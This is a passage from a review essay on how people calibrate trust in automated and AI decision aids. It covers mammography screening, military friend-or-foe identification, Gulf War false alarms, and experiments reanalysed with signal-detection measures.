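| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

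Panels called back three times as many women flagged by one radiologist alone as women flagged by AI alone, but found fewer than half as many cancers in the radiologist-flagged group. They seem to have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags than on a radiologist's, which looks like a clear case of professionals undervaluing a machine.

However, the AI's flags and the radiologists' flags differed in more than their source. Suppose that most AI flags marked something obviously harmless and a few marked something alarming, while most radiologists' flags marked something mildly suspicious. A panel that applied the same standard to both would then call back fewer women with AI flags and find cancer in a larger share of those it called back. To tell whether the panels applied different standards, researchers need to know how many cancers were among the roughly 1,800 AI flags and 1,600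 radiologist flags that the panels dismissed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the investigators planned to look for these cancers once enough time had passed.

Stronger evidence comes from the examinations that the program did not flag. When both radiologists flagged an examination but the program did not, panels still called back more than half of the women, and only nine of these 360 had cancer. When the program also flagged the examination, 137 of 400 had cancer. The panels apparently gave little weight to the program's negative result, although it was very informative. Whether they should have given it more depends partly on values. If they had dismissed every examination that the program did not flag, 623 fewer women would have had further tests, but 18 of those women had cancer.

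### Friend, enemy or unknown

The soldier experiments described earlier were prompted by the problem of soldiers sometimes shooting their own side. According to *Who Goes There*, a report from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, friendly fire accounted for at least a tenth of losses in the few conflicts with good records. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) describes the two main kinds of aid armies have developed for telling friend from enemy. Blue-force tracking shows the positions of friendly units. Identify-friend-foe systems let a soldier send a signal to a possible target, and if the target is a friendly unit with a transponder, the transponder sends back a coded reply.

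A target that replies to such a query is almost certainly a friend, because enemies shouldn't have the code. The lack of a reply is much less reliable evidence and leaves the target "unknown". It may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder is broken or who never had one.

In an invented example, a soldier queries 100 friendly and 100 enemy targets, and working transponders answer 95% of the time. If every friendly target has a transponder, the system leaves 105 targets unknown, and only five of them are friends. If 40 of the friendly targets are allies without transponders, the system leaves 143 unknown, and 43 of them are friends. The share of friends among unknown targets rises from 5% to 30%, although the equipment works as before.

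According to the contingent criterion model, "unknown" should therefore shift a soldier's criterion for shooting less than a third as far when the allies are present as when they are not. The soldier cannot learn this from an overall trust rating, and someone who trained only with fully equipped units would have no reason to suspect it. The soldier experiments did not include this problem, because their aid answered "present" or "absent" and students had no reason to believe one answer more than the other.

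*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, cadets could revise it using advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was described as a person or a machine made almost no difference. In a comparison group of 702 young people with university experience from nine countries, neither description made a significant difference.

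Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest military education as a possible reason. The cadets also changed their answers little more than half as often as the comparison group. However, they had been right 77% of the time in practice, while the comparison group had been right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the difference in skill alone could explain why the comparison group changed their answers more often. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser's testing, but this could not have made them more accurate, because the advice was right only about half of the time regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. They were also still students, with no experience of using such a system in combat.

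Evidence from combat consists mostly of disasters. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The opposite seems to have happened with the Patriot, an air-defence missile system that shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq War of 2003. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes an assessment which concluded that the main human failing was a loss of effective control, meaning that operators no longer made the final decision on whether to fire. These cases show that both disuse and misuse can kill people, but not which is more common, because inquiries seldom examine crews who rightly overrule a system or rightly follow it.

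### False alarms in the Gulf War

Dzindolet and colleagues linked reports of soldiers switching off their automated systems in the 1991 Gulf War to high stakes. Military records point to repeated false alarms as a simpler explanation. Researchers call the resulting loss of response to alarms the cry-wolf effect.

American forces in the Gulf War used 12,000 M8A1 alarms, which detect airborne nerve agents, according to GulfLINK's *New DOD report explains M8A1 chemical alarms used in Gulf War* (1997). Smoke, blowing sand and extreme temperatures could set them off. A Defense Department paper on GulfLINK, the department's website about the war, describes alarms that sounded so often that some soldiers lost confidence in them or turned them off. Daily maintenance may have made the alarms sound more often. The paper recommends a separate signal for a low battery so that units could recognise it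 at once.

Warnings of Scud missiles had a similar history. A declassified Marine Corps report, also on GulfLINK (1997), draws on survey comments from Marines. The first alerts caused some panic, and during some false alarms troops opened thousands of sealed protective suits, which were in short supply. By the start of the ground war, many Marines in the rear no longer went to bunkers or put on their masks when an alarm sounded. Some had never had proper training in what the different signals meant, and one camp changed its signals without telling all of its units.

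These Marines may have been right that the next alarm would probably be false, but still wrong to ignore it. Suppose a Marine starts with no idea how often alarms are real, then hears 20 false ones in a row. By a standard rule of probability, the chance that the next one is real is one in 22. A Marine who considers an unprotected attack more than 21 times as bad as wearing a mask needlessly for a few minutes should still put the mask on. Trust in the alarm could therefore be very low and perfectly calibrated without changing the right response.

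Specialists in one Marine air wing disconnected their automatic alarm under orders, not out of neglect, after too many false alarms. From then on, they sounded it by hand, and only when tracking data showed a missile heading for their area. In effect, a person now applied a stricter criterion in place of the automatic alarm's very lenient one. A stricter criterion usually means more misses, and the report describes missiles that landed without warning. One broke up over the port of Jubayl and fell about 200 metres from Navy ships, one of them carrying ammunition. But the report doesn't connect these failures to the disconnected alarm.

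These records are valuable case evidence because the danger was real and the soldiers had weeks of experience with the alarms. But they rest largely on what people remembered or chose to mention. They don't show how many soldiers ignored alarms, how often they did so, or what the same soldiers would have done with a more accurate system. They also don't compare the machines with human lookouts, and soldiers might have ignored a sentry who had been wrong as often.

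## Experiments that try to correct over-trust and under-trust

Operators in detection tasks notice an aid's mistakes more easily than its successes. They see at once when it is wrong about an easy photograph, but when it is right about one they misjudged, they usually see only that it disagreed with them. Similarly, Marines in the Gulf War could hardly miss a false alarm, but nothing drew their attention to the many hours when no alarm sounded and no missile came.

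Suppose an aid is right on 90% of both easy and hard photographs. Of 100 photographs, 50 are easy, and the operator gets nearly all of them right. The other 50 are hard, and the operator gets 60% of them right. The aid makes five errors on the easy photographs, and the operator can spot these. The aid is also right on 18 of the 20 hard photographs that the operator gets wrong, but without feedback the operator has no way to recognise these successes.

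Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how an automated aid's obvious errors affect people's trust in it. In the first experiment, people searched for targets with an aid that missed some of them, either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and its errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

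In the first experiment, the aid that failed on easy trials did not miss targets on difficult ones, so participants were wrong to become suspicious of it on difficult trials. Their suspicion would have been sensible if the aid were a person, since someone who misses an obvious target will probably miss a hidden one, but a program may fail on different trials than a person would.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies in which Cameron University students searched the Fort Sill slides with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a process while an aid diagnosed process faults. They similarly found that the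 aid's failures affected trust and automation bias more than its correct recommendations did.

In Carragher and Hancock's last face-matching experiment, however, participants often accepted the system's errors even on easy pairs, where the errors were obvious. They saw the system's decision before answering, which may have kept some of them from judging the faces themselves.

A strict test of a remedy is whether it leads operators to follow more of an aid's right advice and less of its wrong advice. Researchers often use a looser test, which is whether the remedy raises trust or reliance. Suppose an operator accepts 60% of an aid's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice when the two disagree, and accepts 75% and 57% after some training. The operator has become more willing to accept advice in general, but is no better at telling right advice from wrong, since d' is about 0.5 both times.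 Over 100 disagreements, the training would raise the operator's correct answers from 60 to about 72 if the aid were right in 90 of them, but lower them from 60 to about 53 if it were right in only 30.

### Feedback on each decision

Telling operators after every decision whether they were right should reveal successes of the aid that they would otherwise miss. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* with 80 students, who judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students averaged a d' of 1.79, or about 81% correct. Half of them then worked with a system that was right 90% of the time, and the other half with one that was right 70% of the time. Everyone practised with feedback, but only half of each group still received it in the main block of 200 products.

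The table compares students' criterion shifts in response to the system's verdicts with the ideal shifts under the contingent criterion model. The ideal figures are based on the assumption that the system's errors were independent of the students' own.

| | 90% system | 70% system |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal shift in the criterion | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| Students' shift without feedback | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Students' shift with feedback | 1.15 | 0.55 |
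| d' without feedback | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| d' with feedback | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| d' with ideal use | 2.83 | 1.98 |

Feedback helped students who used the better system. Those who received no feedback did not do significantly better than they had alone, while those who received it nearly matched the system's d' of 2.6. With the weaker system, students did worse than they had alone, whether or not they received feedback.

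Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students misused the weaker system and should have ignored it. But a 70% system still carries some information, and the students gave its advice roughly the right weight, so their d' must have fallen for another reason. They may have inspected the products less carefully once they had help, or varied the weight they gave the advice from one product to the next. They may also have been tired, since the main block came after 200 other trials. Feedback on accuracy would not necessarily fix any of these problems.

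Feedback increased the weight students gave to both systems, and the increase did not differ significantly between the two. Feedback therefore seems to have raised reliance in general, which helped with the better system because students had been relying on it too little. Even without feedback in the main block, students gave the better system more weight, presumably because of what they had learned during practice.

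The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that feedback also increased trust. On a five-point scale, average trust in the better system was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without, and average trust in the weaker system was 2.1 with feedback and 2.4 without. Students' confidence in their decisions did increase. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to reduce overconfidence, but the students may have been rating their joint result with the system and not their own ability.

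Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students treated the system as a teammate and felt they should take some of its advice but also contribute something themselves. They cite research on advice between people in which even experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices never took more than 40% of the advice they received. If they are right, people might use a human aid similarly. The coupon experiments of 2002 tested feedback, one of the few remedies that researchers have tried with both human and automated aids, but did not measure how much weight people gave the advice on each trial.

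### Explaining why the aid makes mistakes

In the third of their 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues gave students a reason why the aid might err. This increased trust and reliance as much for aids that were worse than the students as for aids that were better. The explanation therefore did not help students match their trust to the quality of the aid.

This is understandable, since operators can't infer much about how often an error will happen from the reason for it. Suppose they learn that a program can mistake tree shadows for soldiers. The program might do so in one photograph in 50 or in one in three. The explanation would help operators tell good advice from bad only if they could check whether a photograph contained such a shadow, and they can't do that once the photograph is gone.

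Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson recommended telling operators about an aid's specific limitations so that they could compare its accuracy with their own. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested a version of this idea with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Before starting, some saw no examples of its predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

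Only this last disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only for trust ratings of individual predictions. It had no reliable effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how far the ratings of individual predictions were from the system's actual performance, while which set of 15 lesions people saw explained about 31%.

The researchers interpret the 31% as a sign that people noticed how well the system did on their set, but it could equally mean that they didn't. If everyone gave trust ratings of about 70% whatever they saw, the ratings would be close to the system's actual performance for some sets and far from it for others, and the set would explain much of the variation in calibration. The trust ratings support the second interpretation, because the set explained only about 6% of the variation in them.

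People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct. They only rated the predictions, so the study can't show whether the disclosure would have changed their decisions. Neither study gave participants an explanation for a human aid's mistakes. People may already excuse a colleague's mistakes as the result of tiredness or distraction. If so, an explanation would raise trust in a person less than trust in a program.

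### Training operators to choose the better source

Some operators know that the aid is better and still refuse it. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce first called this an action error and later an intent error. In 2007, they combined feedback, which should correct misjudgements of the aid's usefulness, with scenario training, which they aimed at intent errors. Together, these reduced disuse to 29%. This is a large improvement on the earlier experiments, in which between 67% and 83% of students refused an automated aid, although the experiments are not exactly comparable.

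But the 29% is good news only if people who received the training still turned down inferior aids.

*Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* attributes intent errors to people's personal investment in their own unaided performance. It calls this rivalry with the machine a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. In the experiment, some participants could rely on themselves or on the automation. Others could rely on another person or on the automation, so they had less personal investment.

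People whose own performance was at stake more often failed to use the automation when they should have (disuse), but less often relied on it when they shouldn't have (misuse). Personal investment therefore made them less willing to use the automation in general. If an employer let a supervisor decide whose answers should count, there would probably be less disuse but more misuse.

People chose the machine over another person more readily than over themselves, so a dislike of machines can't fully explain their reluctance. Attachment to their own work may also play a part. Repeating the comparison with a human aid would show whether people are as reluctant to give up their own answers for a colleague's.

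### Disclosing false alarms

Designers often accept many false alarms from an aid because a miss could be disastrous. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether warning operators about this bias helps. Seventy people from Dalhousie University searched sonar images of the sea floor for mines, with and without a system that drew a box around suspicious objects.

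The system had two settings, and each participant used both. In every 100 images, 50 of which contained a mine, the low setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, while the high setting produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The system was right on 83 images with either setting. Half the participants learned before each block which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

The informed participants trusted the system more, but neither group's trust differed significantly between the two settings. Uninformed participants were slightly more willing to report a mine at the high setting, where their criterion was 1.01, than at the low setting, where it was 1.12. Among informed participants, the criterion barely changed, from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.09 at the high setting. The informed participants' sensitivity (d') was no better than that of the uninformed participants.

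The system did not seem to help participants either. After some practice, they were right on 84% of images without it, 81% with it at the low setting, and 82% with it at the high setting. Disclosure therefore increased their trust in an aid that was not improving their accuracy.

Alarms were right 79% of the time at the high setting and 87% at the low setting. All-clears, when the system raised no alarm, were right 88% of the time at the high setting and 80% at the low setting. An informed operator should therefore trust alarms less and all-clears more at the high setting. Knocton and colleagues report one criterion for each block, which combines responses to alarms and all-clears, so it can't show whether informed participants made these adjustments.

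The instructions may also have confused people. If the alternatives in the published script are in matching order, participants were told that the high setting might detect fewer mines, when it detected more. Telling operators how often an alarm is right would be clearer, and Knocton and colleagues suggest testing this.

The evidence that disclosing accuracy helps people choose between sources is better. In Zhong and colleagues' second study, participants used the displayed accuracy figures to decide which clinicians to follow, human or AI. But choosing between sources is easier than working out which of one aid's verdicts are wrong.

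### Showing how the aid reaches its advice

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested two ways of making an aid's workings more visible. Participants steered a simulated ship away from a collision rather than detecting a target, but as in aided detection tasks, they had to decide whether to follow advice that was sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid based its advice to turn left or right on how far apart the ships would pass, how much the turn would lengthen the route, and the rules of navigation, which usually favoured turning right. Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier experiment by Wickens and others, in which the aid had not used the rules.

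Students followed right advice to turn 72% of the time, up from 66% in the earlier experiment, and wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. A successful remedy should produce both changes, but students still followed right and wrong advice almost equally often. Their d' for telling the two apart, by the earlier measure, was only about 0.1.

We also can't be sure that the explanation caused the change, because Pharmer and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, and the aid had changed as well as the instructions. Only four of the aid's 32 recommendations to turn were wrong, so the figures for wrong advice are based on few cases. The paper also gives two figures for how often students in the earlier experiment followed advice to turn left, 48% and 63%. Students in the later experiment followed it 61% of the time, so whether the rate rose depends on which earlier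 figure is the right comparison.

The second experiment was a fairer test because it compared two groups within the same experiment. Only one group of its 56 students saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The table shows how the recommendations to turn varied with the difficulty of the problem, and its last column covers both groups.

| Difficulty | Recommendations that were right | Confidence displayed | How often students followed the advice |
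|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 9 | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 8 of 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 7 of 12 | 65–69% | 64% |

The confidence ratings made no significant difference. Students who saw them followed 76% of right advice, compared with 75% among those who did not, and 61% of wrong advice, compared with 51%.

Pharmer and colleagues conclude that this form of transparency was ineffective, but the ratings were also poorly calibrated. The share of correct advice ranged from 58% to 100%, while the displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. A student who saw "75%" could not know that advice with this rating was always right. Students in both groups already followed the aid less on harder problems, so ratings with such a narrow range gave them little extra information.

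Telling a partner how confident you are in each case does seem to help when both partners are human. Wiczorek and Meyer note that the pairs studied by Bahrami and colleagues did better when they could communicate, even without feedback on their answers. But people in conversation can learn what a partner means by "fairly sure", which is difficult with a number on a screen.

### Changing when the advice appears

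Operators who see advice before forming a judgement may simply adopt it, so several researchers have tried delaying the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) delayed advice from a real face recognition program that was right on 92.5% of pairs. Participants knew that the program could be wrong but not how often.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the program's verdict alongside some pairs of faces and could request it for others. They requested it only 27% of the time, and tended to follow it when they did. People who requested the verdict did better than those who did not when the program was right, but people did best if they had not requested it when the program was wrong. These effects cancelled out, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict always appeared. People seem to have requested the verdict when they were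 unsure, which is also when they were least able to recognise bad advice.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the program's verdict on two faces but could also request a score for how similar it found them. They requested the score for 12% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, so they were somewhat able to tell which verdicts to doubt. But most verdicts were right, so most of the ones they doubted were right too. People were less likely to accept a verdict after requesting its score, so seeing the score did not remove their doubts.

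The last experiment tested a stricter delay with 86 people. For one set of pairs, they had to answer first, and the program's verdict appeared only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. For other pairs, they saw the verdict at once or received no advice.

When the program contradicted people's first answer, they kept it 84% of the time if it was right and only 41% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad fairly well, with a d' of about 1.2, compared with about 0.4 in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

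Yet they were right on 93.2% of pairs, not significantly more than the 92.3% they achieved when the advice appeared at once. Applying the published percentages to 1,000 pairs shows why. The program is right on 925 pairs, and people's first answers are wrong on about 98 of these. After seeing the advice, people correct 58 of these errors and leave 40. The program is wrong on the other 75 pairs. People first get 56 of these right, but then switch to the wrong answer on 9 of those. On the remaining 19, the program and the person make the same mistake, so no advice appears. The total is 68 errors, compared with 77 when the advice appears at once.

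Participants also knew that they would see the program's verdict only if it disagreed with them, so on the 19 shared mistakes, seeing no verdict appeared to confirm their wrong answer. Even someone who handled every disagreement perfectly could have got at most about 98% of the pairs right.

Kokje and colleagues report that delaying the advice reduced over-reliance, because people accepted visible wrong advice on 0.9% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% when the advice appeared immediately. But the 2.1% includes errors that people would have made without advice, while the 0.9% leaves out mistakes that people and the program shared. The table measures both conditions by how often people's final answers matched the program's.

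| | Advice at once | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the program when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Final answer matched the program when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| d' for separating right verdicts from wrong ones | 2.1 | 2.0 |

By this count, the delay made people agree more with the program whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them better at telling when it was wrong. Each person saw only about three wrong verdicts in each condition, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Because the program was so accurate, agreeing with it more did no harm overall, and people still lost more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

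Kokje and colleagues did not test delayed advice from a person. The closest comparison is the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, in which a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree, so nobody has to change an answer they have already committed to. But this procedure, too, fails to correct a mistake that the first person and the AI both make, because nobody then consults the second person.
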